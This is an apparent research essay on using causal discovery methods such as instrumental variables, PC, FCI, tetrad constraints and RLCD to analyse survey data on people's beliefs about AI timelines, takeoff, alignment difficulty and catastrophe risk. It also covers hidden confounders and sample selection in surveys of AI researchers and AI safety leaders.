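This is the logic of an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes T, is unrelated to people's other characteristics, and affects D only through T. Any difference in D between the two groups would then have to come from T, because random assignment rules out both a shared disposition and reasoning back from D to T. Dividing the difference in average D by the difference in average T estimates the size of the effect. For example, if the group with timelines 17 years shorter had an average D one percentage point higher, expecting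 HLMI a decade sooner would raise D by about 0.6 points.

Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison, but anyone can make it with the public data. With 875 people in one group and 837 in the other, the test has 80% power to detect a difference in D of about 0.14 standard deviations. If the wording shifted T by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of T shifted D by a quarter of one, the difference would be 0.125 standard deviations, which the test would detect 73% of the time. The analyst should first check that the question about D came after the one about timelines in the questionnaire, since wording people had not yet seen could not have affected their answers.

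Either result would be hard to interpret. The wording may change what people report without changing what they believe. D would then be the same in both groups even if people's real timelines strongly affected it, so finding no difference would not show that T has no effect on D.

If the groups did differ, the wording might have affected D directly. One group had just read the figures 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other had just given three probabilities. Either experience could influence the next probability a person gave, regardless of their views on timelines. The wording would then not be a valid instrument, and the calculation would count its direct effect on D as an effect of T.

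Adding the wording to PC as an extra variable can produce a wrong arrow. Suppose the wording changes only the reported T, and people's real timelines affect D. The wording is then related to reported T but not to D, while reported T and D are related to each other. PC therefore makes reported T a collider, with arrows from the wording and from D. The arrow from D suggests that people reason from catastrophe to timelines, but the association actually arises because their real timelines, which the survey doesn't observe, affect both answers.

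A better instrument would change the belief itself. The forecasts in the job-loss experiment described by UC Merced barely changed it. Calculating the estimate involves dividing by the instrument's effect on the belief, so when that effect is close to zero, chance differences between the groups can make the estimate very large or reverse its sign.

According to Ni, a linear system with normal noise can be recovered, even with loops and hidden common causes, if every variable has at least one known instrument that directly affects it and none of the others. For T, K, A and D, that means four randomly assigned pieces of information or argument, which could all go in one survey. The hard part would be writing them, because many arguments for a fast takeoff are also arguments that alignment is hard.

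## What if an important cause was not measured, or the sample was selected?

PC and LiNGAM assume that the survey measured every common cause of the beliefs. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* notes that this is hard to achieve in some psychological studies, and that regression needs the same assumption when researchers use it to estimate causal effects. It is easy to think of common causes that a questionnaire about AI might miss:

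- **Research field.** People who work on language models and people who work on robot hands see different rates of progress and hear different worries.
- **Social circle.** A commenter on the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders listed five communities that think differently about existential risk, including academic machine learning, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and people around Anthropic. Someone who joins one of these communities may pick up several of its views together.
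- **Reading.** A single book can argue for short timelines, fast takeoff and likely catastrophe.
- **General pessimism.** This would also explain why estimates of AI, disease and nuclear risk were correlated in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

Suppose that half of the respondents belong to a social circle that often discusses sudden takeoffs and catastrophes. Within each half, K and D are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, but the averages of both are 1 point higher inside the circle. In the whole sample, this gap raises the variance of each belief from 1 to 1.25 and gives the two beliefs a covariance of 0.25. K and D therefore have a correlation of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, although neither influences the other.

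Holding A fixed does not remove this correlation. If A correlates at 0.5 with D but is unrelated to K and to the social circle, the partial correlation between K and D given A is 0.2/√0.75, or 0.23. With 242 respondents, a test at the 5% level would detect it about 95% of the time. PC would then join K and D with an edge, and a larger sample would make this mistake more likely.

A hidden cause can also escape the tests completely. Suppose that K and D are independent given A, as the chain K → A → D implies. Ni shows that this independence survives if K and A share a hidden cause, H. Predicting A from K then gives a slope of

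b + λ(K) × λ(A) × Var(H)/Var(K)

where b is the true effect of K on A, and λ(K) and λ(A) are the effects of H on the two beliefs. If every variable has a variance of 1 and H has an effect of 0.71 on each belief, the slope is 0.5 even when b is zero. Persuading people to expect a fast takeoff would then change neither A nor D, although the data fit the chain perfectly.

### How FCI works and how to read its output

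Fast Causal Inference, or FCI, is a variant of PC that allows for hidden common causes and selected samples. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) describes the steps. FCI begins by joining every pair of variables with an edge that has a circle at both ends. Like PC, it deletes an edge when it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent when held fixed, and it uses these separating sets to find colliders. It runs more tests than PC because, when there are hidden causes, separating a pair can require holding fixed variables that PC would not try.

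FCI differs from PC mainly in how it draws a collider. PC turns K—A—D into K → A ← D, which makes K and D causes of A. FCI puts arrowheads at A but leaves circles at K and D, because each may share a hidden cause with A rather than cause it. Further rules then replace as many circles as the independences allow.

In a sample without selection, the marks have these meanings:

| Mark or edge | Meaning |
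|---|---|
| Arrowhead at A, on the edge between K and A | A does not cause K |
| Tail (a plain end) at K, on the same edge | K causes A, directly or through other variables |
| Circle (written "o") | The tests cannot determine whether the mark is an arrowhead or a tail |
| K → A | K causes A |
| K o→ A | K causes A, or a hidden cause affects both, or both are true |
| A ↔ D | Neither causes the other, and a hidden cause affects both |
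| K o–o A | Either may cause the other, and a hidden cause may affect both |

An arrow such as K → A doesn't usually rule out a hidden cause that also affects both beliefs, but FCI can sometimes rule one out. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* gives an example in which K and T both cause A, and A causes D. If A and D also had a hidden common cause, holding A fixed would make K and D dependent, because A would be a collider between K and the hidden cause. Finding K and D independent given A therefore rules out that hidden cause. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) overstates the limitation when it says that FCI can never tell whether a causal link is also confounded.

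### A case where FCI reveals the hidden cause

Suppose that K causes A, T causes D, and distrust of AI companies affects both A and D. Distrustful people think alignment is harder and catastrophe likelier, but their distrust does not affect their views on timelines or takeoff. K correlates at 0.5 with A, T at 0.5 with D, and A at 0.4 with D. The other three pairs are uncorrelated. If the survey did not ask about distrust, FCI proceeds as follows:

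1. It deletes the edges K–T, K–D and T–A, each with an empty separating set. The edges K–A, A–D and D–T remain, because those pairs stay dependent whatever FCI holds fixed.
2. In the trio K–A–D, the separating set of K and D does not contain A, so FCI puts arrowheads at A on both edges.
3. In the trio A–D–T, the separating set of A and T does not contain D, so it puts arrowheads at D on both edges.

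The output is now K o→ A ↔ D ←o T, with an arrowhead at each end of the edge between A and D. The reasoning does not depend on the algorithm. If A caused D, then K, which is related to A, would also be related to D. If D caused A, then T, which is related to D, would also be related to A. But K is unrelated to D, and T is unrelated to A. Since A and D are still correlated, something else must affect both. The circles at K and T remain because no conditional independence test can distinguish an effect of K on A from another hidden cause that affects both, and the same is true of T and D.

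On the same data, PC finds the colliders K → A ← D and A → D ← T, which require opposite arrows between A and D. Small samples can produce such a conflict by chance, but *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008) points out that hidden variables can produce it even with unlimited data. In a large sample with few variables, the conflict therefore suggests a hidden cause.

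Software that keeps only one of the two arrows hides that warning. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the final graph with the results of the tests that produced it. If the software keeps K → A → D ← T in this example, the graph implies that K and D are dependent, but one of the ten tests PC ran indicated that they are independent. The paper also recommends repeating the comparison on subsets of the data. Contradictions caused by small samples should become rarer as the subsets grow, while those caused by a hidden variable should persist.

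Hidden causes do not always create a conflict. Suppose that K and D share one hidden cause, T and D share another, and K and T are unrelated. PC returns K → D ← T, which wrongly implies that both premises affect people's p(doom). FCI returns K o→ D ←o T, which allows for the correct explanation, that hidden causes link the premises to p(doom).

If an analyst adds the randomly assigned wording of the timelines question as a variable, PC can draw a false arrow from D to reported T. FCI also avoids this error. It leaves a circle at the D end of the edge, which allows for a hidden common cause, in this case the respondents' real timelines.

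A double-headed arrow does not identify the hidden cause. Zheng and colleagues warn that in questionnaire data, a hidden variable may match a known trait, or it may reflect a style of answering. For example, some people may give high numbers to any question about risk.

Small samples can also produce a double-headed arrow by mistake. In the population used for the first run of PC, A causes D. The test misses the correlation between K and D 38% of the time with 82 respondents, and about 2% of the time with 242. If it misses that correlation and the other tests come out right, FCI returns A ↔ D, which wrongly implies that A has no effect on D.

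### What FCI returns when every belief is correlated

In the favourable case, all the evidence for a hidden cause came from uncorrelated pairs of beliefs. If every pair of the four beliefs stays dependent no matter which other beliefs FCI holds fixed, FCI deletes no edges. Like PC, it then finds no colliders, so every edge keeps a circle at both ends. This output is compatible with any belief causing any other, and with hidden causes behind every pair.

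*Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) points out that conditional independence tests cannot distinguish four variables that share a single hidden cause from four variables that all affect one another. FCI at least avoids PC's mistake of treating every edge as an effect of one belief on another, but we can learn almost nothing from its output about what causes what.

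Surveying AI researchers in general may be more informative than surveying people who have thought about AI risk for years. If some of the pairs that looked uncorrelated in Heninger's spot checks really are independent, FCI could use them to place arrowheads. But noisy answers can also look uncorrelated, and FCI would then draw arrowheads that the underlying beliefs do not support.

### How selection changes a correlation

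A survey of AI safety leaders includes only people who entered the field and rose in it. If short timelines and high perceived risk each draw people into AI safety work, then entering the field is a collider, and surveying only people who entered conditions on it. A safety leader who expects AGI late probably had another reason to join, such as a high D. This selection creates a negative association between T and D, which offsets some or all of any positive association in the wider population.

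To see how large the effect could be, suppose that T and D are normally distributed and contribute equally to a person's inclination to join. Together they account for half of the variation in that inclination, and unrelated factors such as job openings account for the rest. The 10% of people most inclined to join do so.

| Correlation between T and D in the wider population | Correlation among those who join |
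|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | −0.01 |
| 0 | −0.26 |

The correlation of 0.25 in the leaders survey could therefore come from a much stronger link in the wider population. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how strongly either belief affects who joins.

A correlation can also shrink because the sample covers only a narrow range of one belief. If T alone determines who joins, and its standard deviation in the sample is u times as large as in the population, a population correlation of r becomes

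ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

Halving the spread of T reduces a correlation of 0.5 to 0.28. The average difference in D between people whose timelines differ by ten years stays the same, so this slope is better than the correlation for comparing surveys. The slope loses this advantage if D also affects who joins the survey.

The leaders' timelines cover a narrow range. One commenter noted that the middle half of their dates spans about five years, while the middle half in the 2023 expert survey ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Another suggested that the difference came from the questions, because the leaders' survey asked about automating 90% of roles instead of everything. The first commenter replied that it came mostly from asking different people. But the leaders' answers on D were widely spread.

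Selection can also exaggerate a correlation. The 2023 project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics left out most people with middling views. If recruiting this way makes the spread of D 1.5 times as large as in the population, a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.43.

FCI allows for selection, but its conclusions are then weaker. According to *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012), A → D then means only that A affects D or affects who enters the sample. *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018) defines an arrowhead at D to mean that D causes neither the variable at the other end nor selection into the sample. So if D helps determine who becomes a safety leader, a correct graph of the leaders' beliefs cannot have an arrowhead at D, and the pattern that revealed the hidden cause in the favourable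 case could not appear.

Sometimes the independences alone can show that the sample was selected. Suppose T and D are independent given K and A, K and A are independent given T and D, and there are no other independences. The four remaining edges form a ring. If causation can't run in a loop, any set of arrows around the ring creates a collider, which would imply a different independence. FCI therefore leaves all four edges without arrowheads, and Dai and colleagues explain that selection must involve all four variables.

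Dai and colleagues also used FCI with a method that can recover independences among hidden traits from several questions about each trait. In the World Values Survey, an international study of social attitudes, they found a pattern suggesting that people who trust others are more likely to complete the questionnaire. In about 20,000 responses to a personality questionnaire, they found signs that selection depended on agreeableness. Both interpretations are plausible, but the researchers could not check them because they had no data on people who did not respond.

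### Two very different samples

Critics of the leaders survey raised both problems. One attendee argued that the sample was selected because the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas. The same attendee complained that the organisers had then given them widely read memos promoting one of those ideas, the risk that people will use AI to seize power. The memos could be a hidden common cause if only some people read them before answering. Another commenter noted that people who think AGI is distant are less likely to become safety leaders, and that those who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

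An organiser accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk and that some attendees answered after reading the memos. But the organiser thought many had answered before reading them, and added that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent. The organiser thought the effect was real but smaller than the critic implied. The memos mattered more for questions about how to spend resources than for T and D. Selection is a more serious problem than the memos for the correlation between T and D, and the organiser's reply does not resolve it.

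The 2023 expert survey invited people based on where they had published, regardless of their views on risk. Its response rate was only 15%, but Grace argues that concern about AI did not strongly affect who answered. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see at most three pages, only the third of which mentioned extinction. Only about 10% of respondents named the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, so AI safety researchers were probably a small minority. The median risk estimate was the same among respondents who had thought little about the subject as among all respondents.

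Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at about 84%. Those who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates and higher risk estimates, so answers from a representative sample would probably be somewhat more worrying.

Grace's argument is about the median risk, and a sample can have the right median but the wrong correlation. Suppose that people with long timelines and a low D, and people with short timelines and a high D, ignore the invitation more often than everyone else, and at the same rate as each other. The median stays the same, but the correlation between T and D weakens. But a low response rate changes the correlation little if these beliefs barely affect who responds. If T and D together account for 5% of the variation in people's willingness to answer, a 15% response rate reduces a correlation of 0.25 only to 0.23. The expert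 survey is therefore a much better source than the leaders survey for estimating the correlation between these beliefs among AI researchers.

### Partial remedies

A survey can measure suspected causes by asking about research field, region of study, where people first learned about AI risk, and how likely they think disasters unrelated to AI are. In the example of the social circle, comparing people within each half removes the whole correlation between K and D, but a rough measure of the circle would remove only part of it.

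An analyst should not control for everything that correlates with the beliefs. Working in AI safety may be an effect of both T and D, and controlling for it would then create the same bias as surveying only safety researchers. Influences that came before the beliefs, such as a respondent's undergraduate subject, are safer to control for.

**Comparing populations.** Ni describes a method called invariant causal prediction, which uses differences between groups to look for causes of a chosen variable. For D, it works like this:

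1. Take every combination of T, K and A, including none of them. For each, test whether people with the same values of those beliefs have the same distribution of D in every population.
2. Keep the combinations that pass.
3. List the beliefs that appear in all of them.

With tests at the 5% level, the list has at least a 95% chance of containing only direct causes of D, provided that D depends on its direct causes in the same way in every population. If the populations are too similar, the list may be empty. The leaders and the general researchers are a poor pair to compare, because D itself affects who becomes a leader. Successive rounds of the expert survey would be more suitable, because the arrival of ChatGPT may have changed T without changing how people form D.

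Ni also explains how the backShift method can allow for hidden causes. It compares the covariance matrices of several populations by subtracting one from another. If a hidden disposition contributes the same covariance in each population, the subtraction removes it. The remaining differences can reveal the effects between beliefs, even if those effects form loops. The method requires these effects to be the same in every population. It also requires outside events to shift the beliefs independently of one another, and by different amounts in different populations. News about AI often changes several beliefs at once, so it is doubtful that the shifts are independent.

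When a hidden cause cannot be measured, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to account for an edge. Suppose K and D have a partial correlation of r given T and A. The formula for partial correlation shows that also holding the hidden cause fixed would reduce this to zero if the cause's partial correlations with K and D, given T and A, multiply to r. If the cause is equally related to both beliefs, it must account for a share r of the variance in each that T and A leave unexplained.

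| Partial correlation between K and D | Hidden cause's correlation with each belief | Share of the remaining variance it must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 0.33 | 0.57 | 33% |

A weaker hidden cause can make the evidence inconclusive. With 242 respondents and a partial correlation of 0.2, one that explains about 8% of the remaining variance in each belief would make the result non-significant at the 5% level.

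We can judge whether a hidden cause of that size is plausible by comparing it with the measured influences. If field, region and gender together explained 3% of the remaining variance in K and D, another background characteristic would have to be unusually important to explain 20%. General pessimism or a close social circle might well be that important, because either could affect how people answer almost every question about AI.

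## Can the tests tell a shared disposition from belief-to-belief inference?

When every pair of the four beliefs is correlated, FCI returns a graph compatible with almost any explanation. Conditional independence tests check only whether each correlation is zero. The sizes of the correlations provide more evidence, because a single shared disposition fixes the proportions between them, while most patterns of inference among the beliefs do not.

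### What a single disposition implies

In a one-factor model, each answer equals the disposition U times a number called its loading, plus independent noise. If U and the answers all have a variance of 1, a loading is the correlation between an answer and U, and the correlation between any two answers is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for D, 0.7 for A, 0.6 for K and 0.5 for T. Then the correlation between D and A is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

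There are three ways to divide the four beliefs into two pairs. Multiplying the two correlations in each division gives:

- r(A,D) × r(T,K) = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- r(K,D) × r(T,A) = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- r(T,D) × r(K,A) = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products are equal because each multiplies the same four loadings. These equalities are tetrad constraints, and statisticians say a tetrad "vanishes" when the difference between two products is zero. Any two of the equalities imply the third.

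Holding some beliefs fixed weakens the correlation between the others but never removes it. For two answers with loadings a and b, van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2018), in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, prove that the partial correlation always lies between zero and the ordinary correlation, whichever of the other answers one holds fixed. An earlier version of the paper by van Bork and colleagues gives the formula:

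ab(1 − q)/√((1 − a²q)(1 − b²q))

Here q is the share of the variance in U that the answers held fixed can predict. If S is the sum of loading²/(1 − loading²) over those answers, then q = S/(1 + S). With only K held fixed, q is 0.36, and the partial correlation between A and D is 0.45. That correlation could reach zero only if q were 1, which would require the answers held fixed to predict a person's disposition exactly.

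More questions bring q closer to 1, but slowly. If every loading is 0.7, two answers correlate at 0.49. Their partial correlation is still 0.08 with ten other answers held fixed, and 0.01 with a hundred. Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, show that the edges disappear completely only with infinitely many questions. They were answering critics who believed that partial correlations discard whatever all the variables share, which would leave one-factor data with no edges. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) concludes that with few variables, finding edges is not an argument against a factor model.

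Tests on small samples can miss this pattern. The table shows the partial correlation for each pair, holding the other two beliefs fixed, and the chance that a test at the 5% level detects it.

| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation | Detected with 82 respondents | Detected with 242 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.56 | 0.40 | 96% | over 99% |
| K and D | 0.48 | 0.29 | 76% | over 99% |
| T and D | 0.40 | 0.22 | 50% | 93% |
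| K and A | 0.42 | 0.19 | 39% | 84% |
| T and A | 0.35 | 0.14 | 24% | 60% |
| T and K | 0.30 | 0.10 | 15% | 36% |

The three strongest edges all join D to another belief because D has the highest loading. With 82 respondents, the edges most likely to remain after testing therefore form a star around D. No belief in this population influences any other, but an analyst could easily read the star as evidence that people reason to or from p(doom).

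### Chains, and dispositions with an inference added

The chain T → K → A → D implies different proportions. If neighbouring beliefs correlate at 0.6, beliefs two steps apart correlate at 0.36, and T and D at 0.216. The product r(T,K) × r(A,D) is then 0.36, while the other two products are both 0.13. A chain therefore satisfies one tetrad equality instead of three. Some of its partial correlations are also zero, such as the one between K and D given A.

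| Explanation | Pairs with a zero partial correlation | Equal tetrad products |
|---|---|---|
| One disposition behind all four beliefs | None | All three |
| Chain T → K → A → D | T–A, T–D, K–D | Two |
| Each belief directly affects all later ones | None | None |
| One disposition, plus an arrow from A to D | None | Two |
| D alone drives T, K and A | T–K, T–A, K–A | All three |

PC and FCI cannot distinguish the cases in the first and third rows, since neither case has any conditional independences, but tetrads can distinguish them. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result that covers this case. If every pair of beliefs stays dependent no matter which others one holds fixed, and a tetrad still vanishes, at least one hidden variable must connect the beliefs.

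The proof assumes linear effects and no causal loops. It also assumes a stronger version of faithfulness, in which tetrads vanish only because of the graph's structure. Four beliefs that all influence each other equally would break these assumptions. All six correlations would be the same, so all three products would be equal even without a shared disposition.

Tetrad products can also be equal without a shared disposition. If people follow Heninger's recommended procedure and derive D from three unrelated premises, each of the three products includes a correlation of zero, so all three equal zero. An analyst has to check that the correlations are not zero before treating equal products as a sign of a shared disposition.

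The fourth row probably describes beliefs about AI better than the other rows do, because it combines a general outlook with an inference. Suppose a one-unit rise in A directly adds 0.2 to D, while the disposition's total effect on D stays at 0.8. The correlation between A and D rises from 0.56 to 0.66, so its product with r(T,K) rises from 0.168 to 0.199. The other two products don't change. With 242 respondents, the standard error of the difference between two such products is about 0.035, which is larger than the difference itself. Detecting this inference would take more than 2,000 people who answered all four questions.

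Even with enough respondents, the pattern in the fourth row has other explanations. It would also appear if there were two related dispositions, one affecting T and K and the other affecting A and D, or if the beliefs formed a chain and the survey measured the middle ones with noise.

### When p(doom) drives the other beliefs

The hardest case is reasoning back from D. Suppose people start with a sense of how likely catastrophe is and adjust T, K and A to fit, with effects of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. The correlation between T and K is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and all three tetrad products are equal. This is in effect a one-factor model in which D is the factor, with a loading of 1.

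If the survey measures D perfectly, conditional independence tests can still identify this case, because T, K and A are independent of each other given D. Under the disposition in the first example, K and A instead have a partial correlation of 0.21 given D. A test at the 5% level would detect that correlation 90% of the time with 242 respondents and 46% of the time with 82.

But no survey measures D perfectly. A respondent may write 10% on one day and 20% on another without changing their mind. Suppose the reported D correlates at 0.8 with the person's actual belief, which gives the answer a reliability (the share of its variance that reflects the belief and not noise) of 0.64. The reported D then correlates at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with A, 0.48 with K and 0.40 with T. These correlations, and those among T, K and A, are exactly the same as the ones the shared disposition produced.

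The two explanations now imply the same six correlations, so if the variables are normally distributed, they imply the same distribution of answers, and a larger sample would not help tell them apart. The hidden variable is an outlook the survey did not ask about in the first explanation, and the belief it measured imperfectly in the second.

The data also don't show which belief is the hub. The same table results if actual views on alignment difficulty drive the other beliefs, with effects of 0.8 on D, 0.6 on K and 0.5 on T, and the reported A has a reliability of 0.49. It also results from a mixed account in which people infer D from A and then adjust T and K to match their D.

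A second question about D would help to separate the two explanations. If the actual D drives T and K, two equally reliable questions about D must correlate at 0.64, because the tetrad equality also has to hold for the two questions together with T and K:

r(D1,D2) × r(T,K) = r(D1,T) × r(D2,K), or 0.64 × 0.30 = 0.40 × 0.48

If the beliefs come from a shared disposition, two answers about D each reflect that disposition and whatever else the person believes about catastrophe, so their correlation should be above 0.64. For instance, if each answer had a reliability of 0.8, they would correlate at 0.8, and the left side of the equation would be 0.24 instead of 0.192.

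The 2023 expert survey allows a version of this check, because most respondents answered two questions about D. But both questions asked for a probability, so a person's answers could be similar just because of how they use percentages. A correlation higher than the hub implies would therefore be ambiguous, while one close to the implied value would suggest that any disposition separate from D has little effect on the answers.

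### Networks and factor models with the same fit

Psychologists have argued for years about a similar problem. In a network account of depression, for example, worry disrupts sleep and poor sleep lowers mood, while in a latent variable account one underlying disorder causes all the symptoms. The statistical models for these accounts are closely related.

*Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) proves that three different mechanisms can produce exactly the same distribution of binary answers. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes magnetic particles that tend to point the same way as their neighbours. To apply it to our four beliefs, we count each high answer as +1 and each low answer as −1, and let s be the sum of a person's answers. If all pairs of beliefs attract each other equally, and high and low answers are equally common, the probability of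 a set of answers is proportional to exp(σs²), where σ is the strength of the attraction.

With σ = 0.1, the beliefs correlate at 0.28, and 36% of people give four high or four low answers, compared with 12.5% if the beliefs were unrelated. Any of these mechanisms could be responsible:

- **Mutual influence.** Each belief pulls the others towards agreement with it.
- **A shared disposition.** A mathematical identity turns exp(σs²) into an average over a new variable, θ. For any fixed θ, the formula splits into a separate factor for each answer, so the answers are independent given θ. This is the defining property of a common cause.
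- **Selection.** The beliefs are unrelated in the population, but people with consistent views are more likely to enter the sample. The figures match exactly if everyone with four matching answers takes part, along with 30% of those who split three to one and 20% of those who split evenly.

The third mechanism resembles the recruitment of 11 worried people and 11 sceptics for the 2023 project on disagreement about AI risk.

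*An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) explains that networks and latent variables are equivalent when answers have two possible values and beliefs influence each other only in pairs. A single disposition is enough if all the influences are equally strong. Otherwise the equivalent model may need several dispositions, and different sets of loadings can fit equally well.

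The distribution of the disposition must also have a particular shape. It is close to a normal curve when the influences between beliefs are weak, but it can have two humps when they are strong. Marsman and colleagues simulated 10,000 people answering 20 questions, with each person's answers influencing one another. A model with one normally distributed disposition fitted well when the influences were weak and failed when they were strong. Allowing two humps improved the fit considerably. So a population that splits into a worried camp and a relaxed camp could result from beliefs that reinforce each other or from two communities that had different outlooks to begin with.

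The restriction to two values matters for surveys about AI because most of their questions offer more than two answers. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) points out that a neutral answer often has its own meaning, which is lost when answers are coded only as high or low. One example is the answer that alignment is "as hard" as other problems in AI. Waldorp and Marsman show a separate equivalence for normally distributed answers, in which the one-factor model corresponds to a network with an edge between every pair of questions.

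Research on intelligence suggests another explanation for correlated beliefs. Marsman and colleagues describe three theories of why people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general intelligence affects performance on all of them. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that different tests draw on some of the same mental processes, and a more recent theory holds that abilities strengthen each other as they develop. All three theories imply that a one-factor model will fit. Thomson's idea applies naturally to beliefs about AI. If answers about T, K, A and D each draw on a common pool of arguments, such as the argument that AI will soon speed up AI research, people who accept more of those arguments will score higher on all four. This can happen even if they don't have a gloomy temperament or infer one of the four beliefs from another.

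*Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) argues that two explanations can fit equally well without being equally plausible. A restriction that makes sense in one kind of model often has no clear meaning in its equivalent. In our example, one disposition explains six correlations with four loadings. The equivalent network needs six edges whose strengths happen to satisfy the tetrad equalities, and anyone who favours the network has to explain why they do. The same argument can favour a network. A chain explains six correlations with three effects and several zero partial correlations that no single disposition can produce.

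Defenders of networks can also object that nobody has observed the disposition. Kruis and Maris describe a long dispute over whether such hidden variables are real. For beliefs about AI, the objection is weaker when the proposed shared cause is a social circle or a widely read book, which a survey could ask about, than when it is an unspecified gloominess.

Some comparisons favour one explanation over the other. Van Bork and colleagues provide a test that rejects a one-factor model if any partial correlation is stronger than the ordinary correlation or has the opposite sign, and they demonstrate it on 14 questions about extraversion. The test would reject a single disposition in the first population used to illustrate PC, where K → A → D ← T, because holding A fixed raises the correlation between T and D from 0.30 to 0.35. But it would not reject a single disposition if the beliefs formed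 a chain, because holding other beliefs fixed in a chain only weakens correlations.

*Latent Variable Models and Networks* proposes comparing the likelihood of a one-factor model with that of a sparse network, in which many pairs of beliefs have no edge. The two models differ in three predictions about how partial correlations relate to ordinary ones. This comparison could distinguish a chain of inferences from a shared disposition, but it does not cover a dense network, in which every belief affects every other, and it cannot rule out a disposition that operates alongside a few inferences. Kan, de Jonge and colleagues (2020), in *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models*, conclude that standard structural equation modeling programs are unsuitable for comparing networks with latent variable models.

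Fried, in *Lack of Theory Building and Testing Impedes Progress*, uses a simulation to argue that excellent fit does little to support a theory, however good or plentiful the data. Marsman and colleagues recommend intervening instead. If a researcher changes one belief, the others should change too if beliefs influence one another, but not if they only share a common cause. However, the others could also change under a common cause if beliefs affect the disposition in turn. Someone persuaded that catastrophe is likely (D) may become gloomier about AI in general and then revise T and K, although neither follows from D.

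### Algorithms that search for hidden variables

Several algorithms use tetrads or related patterns to add hidden variables to a causal graph. For example, the correlations of T and K with A and D form a two-by-two table. If r(T,A) × r(K,D) equals r(T,D) × r(K,A), one row is a multiple of the other, and the table has rank 1. In a linear model, this means a single variable can account for everything that links T and K to A and D. In the chain T → K → A → D, that variable could be K or A, both of which the survey measured. If no measured belief can play this role, the algorithms add a hidden variable.

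**Tetrad-based clustering** applies this idea to long questionnaires. It looks for groups of questions whose tetrads vanish as they would if the answers shared a hidden cause, assigns a hidden variable to each group, and then looks for causal relations among the hidden variables. It assumes that no answer directly affects another, which rules out belief-to-belief inference from the start unless the survey asks several questions about each belief. The hidden variables can then represent the beliefs themselves.

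**GIN**, short for generalised independent noise, extends the reasoning behind LiNGAM to hidden variables. Suppose one hidden variable, L1, affects T and K, and another, L2, affects A and D. If L1 causes L2, GIN can find the direction as follows:

1. Subtract from A the multiple of K that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with T. This removes everything that came from L1, so the remainder is fully independent of T.
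2. Subtract from K the multiple of A that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with D. Parts of L1 and L2 are still present in both the remainder and D. The two are therefore dependent, provided that those parts are not normally distributed.

Only the true direction gives full independence. Like LiNGAM, GIN needs the shape of the answers' distribution to come from people's beliefs, and its results can be distorted by percentages and rounding. GIN also assumes that answers do not directly affect each other.

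**RLCD**, or rank-based latent causal discovery, allows both hidden variables and direct effects between answers. Dong and colleagues describe three phases:

1. Find which variables remain dependent whatever else is held fixed, as PC does.
2. Within groups of connected variables, look for tables of correlations whose rank is too low for the measured variables to explain, and add hidden variables that would explain it. Start with single hidden variables, then try sets of two or more.
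3. Take out each hidden variable in turn and search again, in case it should have been split into several.

RLCD can find a single hidden variable only if the variable has at least two measured effects with no other cause in the graph, and at least two further neighbours. Four beliefs are therefore the minimum needed to reveal one disposition. Two linked dispositions would need at least three beliefs each.

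RLCD's guarantee also requires that no hidden variable be part of a triangle. A disposition that affects both A and D forms a triangle with them if A also affects D. The guarantee therefore does not cover one of the most plausible explanations for correlated beliefs about AI, which is that people have a general outlook and also infer catastrophe from alignment difficulty.

The method also needs a lot of data. Dong and colleagues tested it on simulated samples of 2,000 to 10,000. They scored each graph from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more of the true edges and adding fewer false ones. On the most general type of graph, RLCD's average score rose from 0.66 in the smallest samples to 0.80 in the largest. PC stayed near 0.32 and FCI below 0.3, as expected, since neither is designed to return a graph that includes hidden variables. In the expert survey, probably 242 people answered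 all four questions, about an eighth of the smallest simulated sample size.

Zheng and colleagues discuss an example of these methods applied to better data, from a personality questionnaire that close to 20,000 people answered online. It had 50 questions, ten for each of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The analysis used RLCD to find the graph and GIN to help orient the arrows between hidden variables. Questions about the same trait mostly clustered around common hidden variables, some of which influenced others. But the graph also had direct arrows between questions, including one joining two openness questions about abstract ideas.

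This result supports neither a pure disposition account nor a pure network account of personality. If beliefs about AI resemble personality in this respect, it may be more useful to ask how much each explanation contributes than which one is correct. A direct arrow between two questions could also reflect similar wording, which makes people answer them alike for reasons unrelated to the trait.

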